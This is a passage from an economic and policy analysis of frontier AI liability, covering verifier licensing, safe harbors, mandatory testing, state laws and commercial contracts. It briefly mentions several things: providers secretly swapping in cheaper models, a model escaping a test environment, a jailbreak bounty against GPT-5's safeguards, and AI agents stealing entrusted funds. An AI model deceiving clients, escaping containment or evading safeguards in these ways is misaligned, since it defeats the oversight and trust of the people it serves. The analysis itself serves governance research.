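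The bill's size thresholds would probably exclude the developer in the running example. Companies of that size most need outside pressure because damages affect them least, though they may also be less likely to build the most dangerous models.

A developer above the thresholds would have to retain a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to file another report. It would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish each regular report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

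These verifiers would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. They could recommend changes but not fine anyone. A developer that failed to hire a verifier or denied it access could owe up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no specific fine for rejecting a recommendation, though regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

The bill would require every developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. The developer could not make the auditor's fee depend on the findings, and neither company could have a financial interest in the other. The bill does not expressly apply these rules to licensed verifiers, who have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. Instead, the Under Secretary would write rules on verifiers'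 conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding, and would have to find that each applicant was independent of the AI industry.

A verifier that failed would risk little more than losing its license. The bill forbids verifiers to mislead knowingly but lists no fines for them. It also keeps the liability shield from the June draft. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. If an AI system caused $10 billion of property damage but hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the verifier, even if it had deliberately hidden the danger.

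Verifiers are presumably shielded from liability because few organizations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. The shield also removes less deterrence than it seems to, since a small verifier could never have paid for the damage from a catastrophe. But it leaves a verifier with little to lose except its license and its reputation.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Weil objects that developers will choose lenient verifiers. In all these proposals the developer would typically select and pay its verifier, so a strict verifier risks losing the contract even if its fee doesn't depend on what it finds. Competition, which is supposed to improve verification, would then make it more lenient. Weil compares verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities looked for the agency that would give them the best rating.

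A safe harbor makes this problem much worse. Suppose one verifier requires the $10 million of testing and another does not, and either certificate gives full protection from strict liability. Any developer saves $10 million by choosing the lenient verifier, which could charge almost that much extra and still be the cheaper choice.

Without the safe harbor, the developer with $700 million saves only $3 million by choosing the lenient verifier, because skipping the tests adds $7 million to its expected damages. A developer with $10 billion would lose $90 million by skipping them, so it has no reason to choose a lenient verifier. Full protection therefore gives even the richest developers a reason to look for a lenient verifier.

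Supporters of private verification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that an appliance mostly endangers its buyers, who therefore want serious tests, while a rogue AI agent may harm third parties. Fire insurers also backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and in its early decades they covered the losses from its mistakes. This is one reason Weil would rather have insurers hire the experts.

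Weil also objects that a safe harbor narrows a developer's effort to whatever earns the certificate. In the running example, a second $10 million of testing would halve the risk again, from 1% to 0.5%, and prevent another $50 million of expected harm. A developer with $10 billion would pay for that testing under strict liability, since it would reduce the developer's expected liability by the full $50 million. If the certificate required only the first $10 million of testing and gave full protection from liability, the developer would save nothing by doing the second round.

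Negligence has a similar weakness, but a court decides the standard of care after the accident, so a cautious developer may take extra precautions. With a certificate, the developer knows in advance how much safety work is enough. Ball's safe harbor reduces this problem by covering only misuse, so developers still have a reason to keep improving the containment of their own agents.

The FRONTIER Act could narrow safety effort even without a safe harbor. Its verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the model in the running example had expected benefits of $300 million, it would pass without any testing, because its expected harm is $200 million. Yet testing would prevent $100 million of expected harm at a cost of $10 million. Regulations could require more, but read literally, the standard is easiest to meet for the most valuable models.

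### Whether the threat of revocation is enough

Supporters reply that government can revoke the license of any verifier that is too lenient. Under Ball's plan, revocation would end the safe harbor for all of that verifier's clients. If one client caused a major accident, the others could lose their protection too, so companies have a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lax. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct.

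The threat of revocation deters rich developers much more than poor ones. Suppose a developer saves the $10 million by using a lenient verifier and releases an untested model, and the government might revoke the license before any accident. A developer that could pay for the whole $10 billion accident would lose protection worth $200 million, so even a 5% chance of revocation would deter it. The developer with $700 million would lose only $14 million, so the chance would have to be above 71% to deter it.

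If government acted only after the verifier's other client caused an accident, the chance would be 2%, too low to deter either developer. A developer that loses its protection can also seek a new certificate from another verifier, which weakens the threat.

Verifiers also need a reason to be careful. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a game-theory model in which each verifier decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and developers see its choice before deciding how safe to be. Careless developers work faster but risk a disaster. If government pays every verifier the same amount because it cannot tell good ones from bad, none of them invests. Paying verifiers a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch also fails. Good verifiers deter developers from being unsafe, which leaves no bounties to earn, so verifiers have little reason to keep investing.

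The payment scheme that works in the model pays verifiers unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behavior. When the risks are uncertain, a market run this way balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation. But it depends on the government monitoring the market closely.

A license can work the same way, since a verifier keeps its income until government catches it missing something. Suppose careful work costs 1 and government discovers one miss in ten. Careful work is then worthwhile only if the verifier stands to lose at least 10. If government discovers half of all misses, a potential loss of 2 is enough. A license is worth that much only if it brings in enough future profit, which price competition tends to reduce.

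The July bill comes closer to this scheme than the June draft did. The draft would have required the government to revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turned out to be too dangerous, and it stated no exception for a verifier that had reported the problem. The July version makes an exception if the verifier identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure happened because the developer refused to make it. This protects the license of a verifier that criticizes a developer honestly, even if the verifier loses the client.

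Weil answers that someone in government would have to know when a verifier had been too lenient. Supporters turned to private verifiers because government supposedly lacked the expertise to judge AI models. If government could reliably judge the verifiers, much of the reason for hiring them would disappear. Hadfield and Clark accept part of this. They write that governments must build the technical expertise to evaluate private regulators, or the threat to the regulators' licenses will not be realistic.

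Accident records would not be enough to judge a verifier. Hadfield and Clark's examples include car crashes and illegal bank transactions, which happen often enough to compare private regulators, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a verifier has five clients that each release one model a year. The chance of no catastrophe in five years is 78% if all of them do the testing, and still 60% if none of them does.

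Government could learn far more by testing the verifiers directly. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials test a private regulator's procedures by trying to break into drone systems. For AI, officials could plant hidden faults in models and see which verifiers find them. Suppose a careful verifier finds 90% of such faults and a careless one finds 30%. If government planted four faults and revoked the license of any verifier that missed more than one, it would catch 92% of careless verifiers and wrongly punish 5% of careful ones. The planted faults would have to look real, or a verifier could recognize and report them while staying quiet about the faults in its client's model.

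Planting good faults takes much the same skill as evaluating models, but fewer people than assessing every developer all year. So revoking licenses requires the expertise that government was said to lack, but less of it. Ball concedes in a footnote that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes have hired able experts. Ball's stronger complaints are that agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress underfunds them. For example, the office that enforces export controls on AI chips relies on outdated computer systems despite support from both parties. Those problems would also affect an office that licensed verifiers.

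The FRONTIER Act would give such an office a demanding job. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the verifier's plan adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and would later have to notice if the verifier's methods had become obsolete. Panels of outside experts could advise. The June draft would have charged verifiers fees to cover the cost of licensing them, but the only fees in the July bill are for registering developers.

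The bill offers one way to reduce the expertise officials need to oversee verifiers. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and if the two verifiers disagreed, officials would know which findings to examine. This would help less if both verifiers depended on the same few developers for income.

Revocation also requires enough other verifiers to take over the work. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each private regulator's share of the market, but very few developers would meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, and they might not support many verifiers. If only one verifier had the capacity to assess them, revoking its license would leave its clients unable to obey the law, so officials would be reluctant to revoke it.

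## The case for public rules and testing before release

A public rule can influence a developer that has too little money for damages to deter it. In the running example, the developer with $700 million skips $10 million of testing because the tests would save it only $7 million in expected damages. If the law required the tests and the developer were sure to be fined for skipping them, a fine of just over $3 million would change its decision, even though the accident could do $10 billion of harm. The developer can afford that fine and would owe it whether or not an accident followed. But regulators have to know that the tests are worth requiring and find out whether the developer ran them.

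### Liability and regulation on four counts

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability and regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

The best argument for liability is that the developer knows more about its model than the regulator does, because the developer ran the tests. But the effect of liability depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn of a "winner's curse", a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimates the value of the prize. The companies most eager to release models may likewise be the ones that most underestimate the danger.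 A rule requiring minimum precautions applies to these companies whatever their estimate.

No developer could pay in full for the largest catastrophes, which is a reason to regulate those risks. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider unlimited liability unfair.

For many harms, the chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit also favors public rules and testing before release. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Developers are less likely to escape a lawsuit over a conspicuous incident. California, for example, sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face breach.

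Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, since courts act only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to check careful developers as well as careless ones. This advantage is small for frontier AI because few companies build the most advanced models and lawsuits about those models are likely to be long and technical.

The case for regulation is therefore stronger than the case for liability when the harm is catastrophic, provided that the regulator knows enough to write sensible rules. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally better, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. In the running example, a rule requiring the first $10 million of testing would make the developer with $700 million do it. A developer with $10 billion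 that faced strict liability would also pay for the second round of testing, even without a rule.

### Regulation in the lead, lawsuits in the gaps

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one. They want lawsuits to fill the gap until the United States has adequate rules, and to supplement those rules afterwards.

Van der Merwe and colleagues give several reasons for keeping lawsuits. A court can judge a new danger before an agency has updated its rules, and companies may find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than one agency. Courts also often treat the breach of a safety rule as powerful evidence of negligence, which raises the cost of breaking it. Compliance is normally only evidence of care, so a developer still has a reason to do more than the rule requires. This is why they, like Weil, are wary of safe harbors.

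The main objection to using both is that they may discourage useful models. A developer does not collect all the benefits of its work, so making it pay for all the harm could stop releases that would do more good than harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge this risk, especially under strict liability.

### Mandatory testing with capped liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model these tools formally in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which they have revised several times. In the January 2024 version, a developer first chooses how novel an algorithm to build. Greater novelty brings larger benefits but more uncertainty about harm. The developer then either releases the algorithm to everyone or tests it on a very small group, which reveals the harm exactly. In a second period, the developer decides whether to sell the algorithm to everyone or withdraw it.

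The developer is a monopolist that charges customers the full value of the algorithm, so its revenue R equals the total benefit. The developer and each of the N members of the public suffer harm e if the algorithm is released. Without regulation, the developer releases it if R is at least e, but society gains only if R is at least the total harm, (N + 1)·e.

For example, an algorithm might earn $1 billion per period and have a 10% chance of doing $20 billion of harm per period. Immediate release would bring $1 billion of benefits and $2 billion of expected harm, so both society and a developer with unlimited liability would want to test it first. But limited liability in the model caps damages at the developer's revenue for the period, so the developer expects to pay only 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, and releases the algorithm untested.

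Once a test shows whether an algorithm is harmful, the liability cap no longer distorts the developer's decision to release it. If the algorithm is harmless, the developer owes nothing and sells it. If it is harmful, damages take all the revenue, so the developer gains nothing by selling it. A government that requires the test can therefore leave the release decision to the developer.

| Policy | Novelty of the algorithm | First period | Release after a test |
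|---|---|---|---|
| Government controls testing and release, no liability | Too high | Right | Right |
| Capped liability alone | Not the best level | May skip a worthwhile test | Right |
| Mandatory testing alone | Not the best level | Right if a test is worthwhile | Releases some harmful algorithms |
| Mandatory testing and capped liability | Right if a test is worthwhile | Right if a test is worthwhile | Right |

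Approval alone fails because the developer still chooses what to build. An algorithm with $1 billion of benefits and $900 million of harm would be approved, since society would gain a net $100 million. The developer would gain the whole $1 billion, so it would have too strong a reason to pursue risky designs.

The one drawback of combining mandatory testing with capped liability is that it delays algorithms that were already safe enough to release. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this drawback small because a test usually takes up little of an algorithm's life. Their argument is weaker for AI models that developers replace quickly. For example, a one-month test of a model that would otherwise be in use for six months loses a sixth of its benefits.

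### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

The early result depends on the test revealing the harm exactly. In the May version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that some uncertainty remains after the test, and capped damages then still lead to excessive releases. In the running example, too, the developer with $700 million could complete the required testing and still gain from releasing a model that was not worth the risk.

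The newer version also considers developers that are more optimistic than the regulator, which cannot observe their beliefs. Such optimism weakens liability even without a cap. In the example of the $20 billion harm, a developer that puts the chance at 1% instead of 10% expects to pay $200 million in damages, so it releases the algorithm at once to earn $1 billion.

The government could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm the government expects the release to do to others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. A charge of $2 billion would prevent an immediate full release, whatever the developer believed. But taxes fail to get the developer to choose the right size of test. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it sees more value in testing and wants to include more people than is best for society. The right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, but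 if the government asked, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single rate for all developers would leave some testing on too many people and others on too few, and could at best balance these errors.

The proposed solution is a two-stage rule, which Guerreiro and colleagues had already reached by March 2025. If the regulator thinks the risk is low enough, it allows immediate release. Otherwise it limits the test to

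κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)) users, with a maximum of κ.

N is the population and κ is the number of users that guarantees an informative test. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means small tests reveal more. Λ is the expected future gain per person from having the results, divided by the expected loss from adding one more user to the test.

Suppose N is 300 million, κ is 3 million, α is 0.5 and the regulator puts Λ at 0.01. The regulator then limits the test to 750,000 users, which gives it a 50% chance of being informative. A developer that put Λ at 0.02 would want to test on all 3 million. Every developer more optimistic than the regulator wants a larger test than the limit allows, so they all test on 750,000, and the regulator doesn't need to know what each one believes. The regulator then uses the results to approve full release or order a withdrawal. In the model, this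 achieves the social optimum even under limited liability.

Financial regulators already use a version of this approach. Since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced its "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, more than 50 regulators have let companies test products on a limited number of customers. In April 2026, Anthropic chose to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model while it learned more about the risks.

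The model measures social welfare using the regulator's own beliefs, so the rule is only as good as those beliefs. An overly fearful regulator would block useful algorithms. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. The two-stage approach also requires that the developer can reverse the release. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, so the regulator must decide once, based on the expected harm.

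The 2026 result is also compatible with the earlier finding that approval alone encourages overly risky designs, because in the newer model the developer has already designed its algorithm and no longer chooses how novel to make it. If a government relied only on the two-stage rule, developers could still pursue designs that were too risky.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Many companies adapt a general-purpose model for a particular use, such as medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only these companies can make the final product less safe.

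In the paper's simplest model, an upstream developer builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A downstream company then adds more safety. Customers pay in proportion to the product's final safety, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The table assumes an equal split of revenue.

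| Rule | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| General model must reach 0.5 and final product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the downstream company adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so every unit of upstream effort makes the final product safer. Under the 0.49 rule, the upstream developer knows that the downstream company will make up any shortfall, so it adds nothing and still collects half the revenue. The downstream company makes almost no profit, but that is better than leaving the market. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces final safety to that minimum, which can cut safety by almost a quarter.

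The result depends on the downstream company being able to replace the upstream developer's safety work. That may be possible for filtering bad medical advice, but a company that builds an app on a model probably cannot remove the model's ability to break out of a test environment. In the model behind the result, the two companies also fix their revenue shares in advance and cannot make a binding agreement about safety. In another model, by Tsoy, backfiring does not occur.

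Rules that bind both companies avoid the problem and can raise both companies' profits, as the last row shows. Each company wants the other to invest more but cannot trust its promise to do so, and the law makes that promise credible.

### What the state laws require

Three states have passed frontier AI laws, all of which put the main duties on the upstream developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents, and protect whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). "Large" means more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for the New York details below and for California's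 reporting deadline.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

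The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements. Auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 shows that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

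These laws are much weaker than the two-stage rule because none of them requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Developers largely write their own standards. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, but a developer that never promised the $10 million of testing could skip it without breaking its framework. So the fines give developers some reason to promise less.

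### How the fines compare with the cost of safety

One million dollars is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. It is also a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that California's law uses as one threshold for a catastrophe, according to AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

A small fine could still work if it covered the gap between the cost of testing and what testing saves the developer. In the running example, that gap is $3 million under strict liability. Even if the state were certain to discover the breach, a single $1 million fine would be too small, and the $3 million Illinois maximum for later violations would only just cover the gap. The $10 million maximum that California abandoned would have been enough if the state had discovered more than 30% of breaches. Total fines might be higher if a developer committed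 several violations at once, for example by also making false statements.

The laws may have a larger effect through ordinary lawsuits. Under negligence, with a court that decides one case in four wrongly, the developer with $700 million saves only $8.75 million by running tests that cost $10 million, so it skips them. Suppose its framework promised the tests and an Illinois audit showed that it had not run them. If that evidence made a court certain to find it negligent after an accident, testing would save it $12.25 million, so it would have reason to test even without a fine.

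Courts might not use the evidence this way. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the New York and Illinois laws expressly give victims no right to sue over a violation. A victim would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and persuade the court that the broken promise showed a lack of care.

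## The case for reputation and commercial contracts

A developer that never faces a lawsuit or a fine can still lose customers. Companies that build on its models can demand tests, refuse to renew their contracts or insist that the developer cover certain losses. Supporters of reputation and private contracts think customers already reward much of the safety effort that courts and officials try to compel. They also think two companies negotiating over a known use can divide its risks better than a judge can after an accident.

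### Contracts in place of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who proposed the safe harbor for certified developers, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that a contract is the best way for a developer and its customer to divide responsibility for foreseeable harms. American software companies have long sold their products "as is", with terms of service that disclaim liability, but Ball doubts that this protection will last for AI. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products when they adopted strict liability in the last century, as Ball recounts in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*.

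In Ball's sketch, AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, with terms that depend on the estimated risk. A developer might promise a florist millions of dollars beyond what the florist's own insurance would pay, but offer a hospital much less. Cloud computing companies already cover customers' losses from low-risk uses, often out of their own funds. Developers would compete on contract terms, and the law would shield participating developers from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and make developers publish enough about their models for customers to judge the risk. Business customers would know in advance what they would receive after a failure, whereas lawsuits bring large awards to a few victims and little to the rest.

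*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) also predicts that companies will compete on such promises, but it gives the law a larger role. In its model, each company that uses AI agents bears only part of the harm from work it has not checked, so it checks too little. Buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, so the cheaper unchecked work drives out checked work. Once strict liability or compulsory insurance makes failures expensive, companies start to sell what the paper calls an "indemnified outcome", a result the seller will pay for if it goes wrong. If this is right, private contracts work best at dividing up liability that the law has already created.

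### What competition does for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* formally models how much the market rewards safety without such laws. One provider licenses a general-purpose AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for travelers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses goodwill or pays a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

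The agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and also helps it take sales from its rivals, which doesn't add to the industry's profit. Suppose five agencies sell services that score 0.5 on the model's 0-to-1 similarity scale. Each then values a cut in its accident costs at 2.3 times what the cut is worth to the industry. If doubling the safety data halves the accident costs that training can prevent, each chatbot gets about 1.5 times as much data as would maximize industry profit.

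That may still be too little for society. When the paper adds consumers' gains from the product to profits, five such agencies invest slightly too little and nine invest too much. This measure leaves out harm to third parties and the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which the paper treats separately.

The provider may invest too little in training because its training helps every agency, while bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Suppose it captures half of the gain, and 100 of its general examples are only as useful as 10 of an agency's own. It then collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference with their own training, so the chatbots are just as safe but cost more to make safe. This extra training helps only with problems that the agencies can fix in their own chatbots. All the agencies would gain by jointly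 paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its own fee and nobody arranges a joint payment.

In the model, moving an existing liability from an agency to the provider doesn't change anyone's profits or safety spending, because the provider raises its fee to match. For example, if mistakes cost the agency $10 per thousand conversations and a new law makes the provider pay $4 of that, the provider charges $4 more. A liability that nobody bore before increases safety spending if more training would prevent most of the accidents, but it can reduce spending if most of them would happen anyway.

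The provider can pass on liability without changing safety only if the two sides can write the agency's safety effort into their contract, as they do in this version of the model, and both can pay what they owe. Limited liability violates the second condition. If an agency with $1 million causes a $100 million loss, its victims recover almost nothing. If the law makes a provider with $700 million pay instead, the victims recover the full loss and the provider has a reason to prevent the accident.

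The paper models small errors that become steadily rarer as training data increase, and assumes they cost little compared with the size of the business. It excludes catastrophic risk, so its finding that competition encourages safety applies to chatbots that give bad advice but cannot be extended to models that might cause a disaster.

### Repeated dealing and new names

Customers often cannot see safety effort even after paying for it, so a seller's main reason to make the effort may be the next sale. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a company that buys answers from AI models and resells them. It can spend money on checking each answer, and nobody else sees whether it does. A customer who receives a false answer leaves for good. If the company cares nothing about future sales, it checks nothing. Otherwise it is willing to check as long as

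cost of checking ≤ δ × (reduction in the chance of a false answer) × (value of keeping the customer).

Here δ is the value to the company of a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now.

In the paper's numerical example, 20% of unchecked answers are false. Spending 0.125 per answer on checking cuts this to about 10%. If δ is 0.95, the company must earn 0.19 above its costs on every answer for the customer to be worth keeping. If δ is 0.75, it must earn 0.54. Competition can reduce the margin to this level but no further, because customers would realize that a cheaper seller had no reason to check. The margin is therefore a rent, like the one a payer must leave to an evaluator it cannot fine.

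The company checks more carefully when more of its customers would lose a lot from a mistake. Services for lawyers and doctors should therefore be more reliable and more expensive than services for entertainment. In the same example, once such customers make up about a quarter of the market, the company also switches to a more accurate, more expensive AI model.

This model suits errors that customers notice and suffer themselves. It understates the effect of reputation in one respect, because it assumes new customers haven't heard of past mistakes, whereas a real developer's failures make the news. But reputation is a much weaker incentive when failures are rare, because effort then does little to change the chance of losing customers.

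Reputation can also fail if a seller can abandon a bad name and return under a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies this problem among AI agents that sell services over blockchains, where a new identity costs very little. A good record brings an agent more business, but the agent can at any time steal part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a poor record or none.

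A better reputation brings an agent more future fees but also more money to steal, so it can make cheating more tempting. In the paper's baseline, the agent can steal 70% of the business it handles in one period, or earn an honest fee of 6% every period. If its reputation changes very slowly and it values a dollar in the next period at 95 cents, its future fees are worth 120% of one period's business, so a better reputation strengthens its reason to stay honest. If it instead values that dollar at 90 cents, the fees are worth only 60%, and the temptation to steal grows with its reputation.

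How quickly an agent can rebuild its reputation matters, as does the price of a new name. All else equal, having to start again from nothing deters an established agent more than keeping a damaged name, which retains part of the old record. Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. This works even if names do not last, but it ties up honest agents' money too, and an agent without assets cannot pay it. A large developer would find it hard to abandon its name, since its contracts and customers are tied to one legal entity. A small testing contractor could close and reopen under a new name much more easily.

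### Five ways to pay for hidden work

Contract terms can make up for some of the shortcomings of reputation. The table compares five ways to pay a developer or contractor whose effort the customer cannot see.

| Payment | What it rewards | What it neglects | What limited liability does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Delivering something and keeping the client | Quality that the client cannot see | Limits what the client can recover after a failure |
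| Pay per flaw found | Finding flaws that are easy to count | Flaws that are hard to find, and evidence that none remain | Rules out a fine for missing a flaw |
| Held-back pay | Avoiding visible failures until the payment date | Failures that appear later | Makes held-back pay useful as a substitute for a fine |
| Indemnity | Avoiding the losses it covers | All other losses | Caps the promise at what the promisor owns |
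| Pay based on a running audit | Good measured results at every stage | Anything the audit does not measure | Leaves the provider a rent |

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* analyzes several of these for a client that cannot tell which AI model is doing its work. On one coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks at about $27 each, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at about $8 each. A provider that promised Opus for a fixed fee could secretly use Sonnet and keep the savings of about $19 per task.

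Paying for each solved task may not help if the client needs only one solution and then leaves. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it uses. It would expect to spend about $44 before the first success with Opus and $16 with Sonnet, so it would use Sonnet.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws in a developer's system, give testers a limited incentive to search. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5 past its safeguards on all ten questions in a biology and chemistry set. A tester who saw a 10% chance of winning would expect to earn $2,500 and would not spend more than that on the search. Bounties suit people with few assets, because a tester who fails owes nothing. But a tester who searches carefully and finds nothing also earns nothing, even though the developer would value that result. When a tester does find a flaw, the developer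 still has to decide whether to fix it.

A client can hold back pay until it sees results. If the contract has a known length, the cheapest way on average to get the better model is to pay only if every task succeeds. This fails if the client leaves at the first failure, because the contract then always ends in a failure, so the provider never gets paid. Even if the contract runs to its end, a provider that fails early has nothing left to gain by working well. The provider must also cover its costs while it waits, and the smallest contractors may be unable to.

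In 2023, Microsoft promised that if business customers of its Copilot tools had used the built-in content filters, it would defend them against copyright claims and pay any resulting damages. This indemnity gives Microsoft a reason to keep its tools from copying protected work, and the condition discourages customers from being careless. Customers want the indemnity because copyright owners can sue them, so this private promise also depends on a legal claim.

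Indemnities are least reliable when many customers need them at once. Suppose the developer with $700 million promises up to $5 million to each of 1,000 customers. It can pay a few claims. But the customers all use the same model, so one flaw could affect all of them and lead to $5 billion in claims, of which the developer could pay only 14%.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* recommends paying a fixed sum when the contract ends if the results so far are at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. In the coding example, the client would pay if at least 56% of the tasks had succeeded. After ten tasks, Opus would pass this test 66% of the time and Sonnet 38%. Using Opus would cost the provider an extra $190, so the payment would have to be at least $675 to make Opus worthwhile. The provider would then receive about $444 on average for work that cost it $270, and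 it would keep the difference as a rent because the client cannot fine it for bad results.

A client that might leave at any time would have to offer at least as much. An honest provider would go unpaid about a third of the time after ten tasks. A more lenient test would reduce that risk but require a larger payment. The audit can also work without knowledge of the cheaper model, by collecting evidence that quality has fallen below a promised level. But the audit covers only what the client measures. If the quality score leaves out the chance of a catastrophe, the provider has no reason to reduce that chance.

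Measuring quality also costs money. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, suggest that clients begin with a cheap check and pay for a detailed inspection only if the first result justifies it. In one of their examples, good work costs 1 and is worth 2, but the cheap check reveals nothing and an inspection costs 1, so inspecting every time would use up the whole gain. The client could instead inspect one time in ten and pay 10 whenever it found good work. The average inspection cost would fall to 0.1, leaving the client a gain of 0.9. But an inspection that found good work would cost the client 11 in total, so the provider would have to trust the client not to give in to the temptation to skip the inspection once the work was done.

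### Harm to people outside the contract

A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional says that Ball's argument misses the main question of what a developer at fault owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for bystanders. But every dollar promised to a bystander costs the developer and its customer a dollar and gains them nothing, so they would promise as little as the law allowed. If the law also shielded the developer from lawsuits, the bystander would have to accept whatever the two companies had agreed.

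Customers have a reason to pay for safety if they share the danger. In the running example, testing costs the developer $10 million but saves it only $7 million. Suppose 4% of the $10 billion harm would fall on its customers. Testing would spare them $4 million of expected harm. The developer could compensate them for very little of this, so they would pay up to about $3.7 million more for a tested model, which is enough to make the developer test. But customers would pay nothing extra if all the harm fell on outsiders, or if they could not tell a tested model from an untested one.

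When AI developers share a reputation, each can also free ride on the others' testing. Suppose an accident would cost the industry $1 billion in future profits. If customers blamed only the company responsible, testing would save that company another $10 million, on top of the $7 million, and it would test. If customers lost trust in all AI and five developers shared the loss equally, testing would save the company only another $2 million. The total of $9 million would be less than the tests cost, so it would skip them, even though testing would also save the other four developers $8 million. Reputation therefore works best if customers can tell developers apart and move to a safer one after an accident.

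Ball accepts that contracts alone would probably not cover catastrophes, such as an accidental pandemic caused by a drug company's research with AI. Managers tend to ignore such extreme losses instead of spending money to prevent them. For these risks, Ball suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards aimed only at preventing catastrophes.

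## Do capped losses reduce care, and does insurance restore it?

In the running example, a developer with $700 million skips testing that a richer developer would pay for. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI developers, but economists have tested similar ones on chemical plants, oil wells and gas stations, where the law changed for some companies but not others and harm happens often enough to measure.

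### Pollution after parent companies became harder to sue

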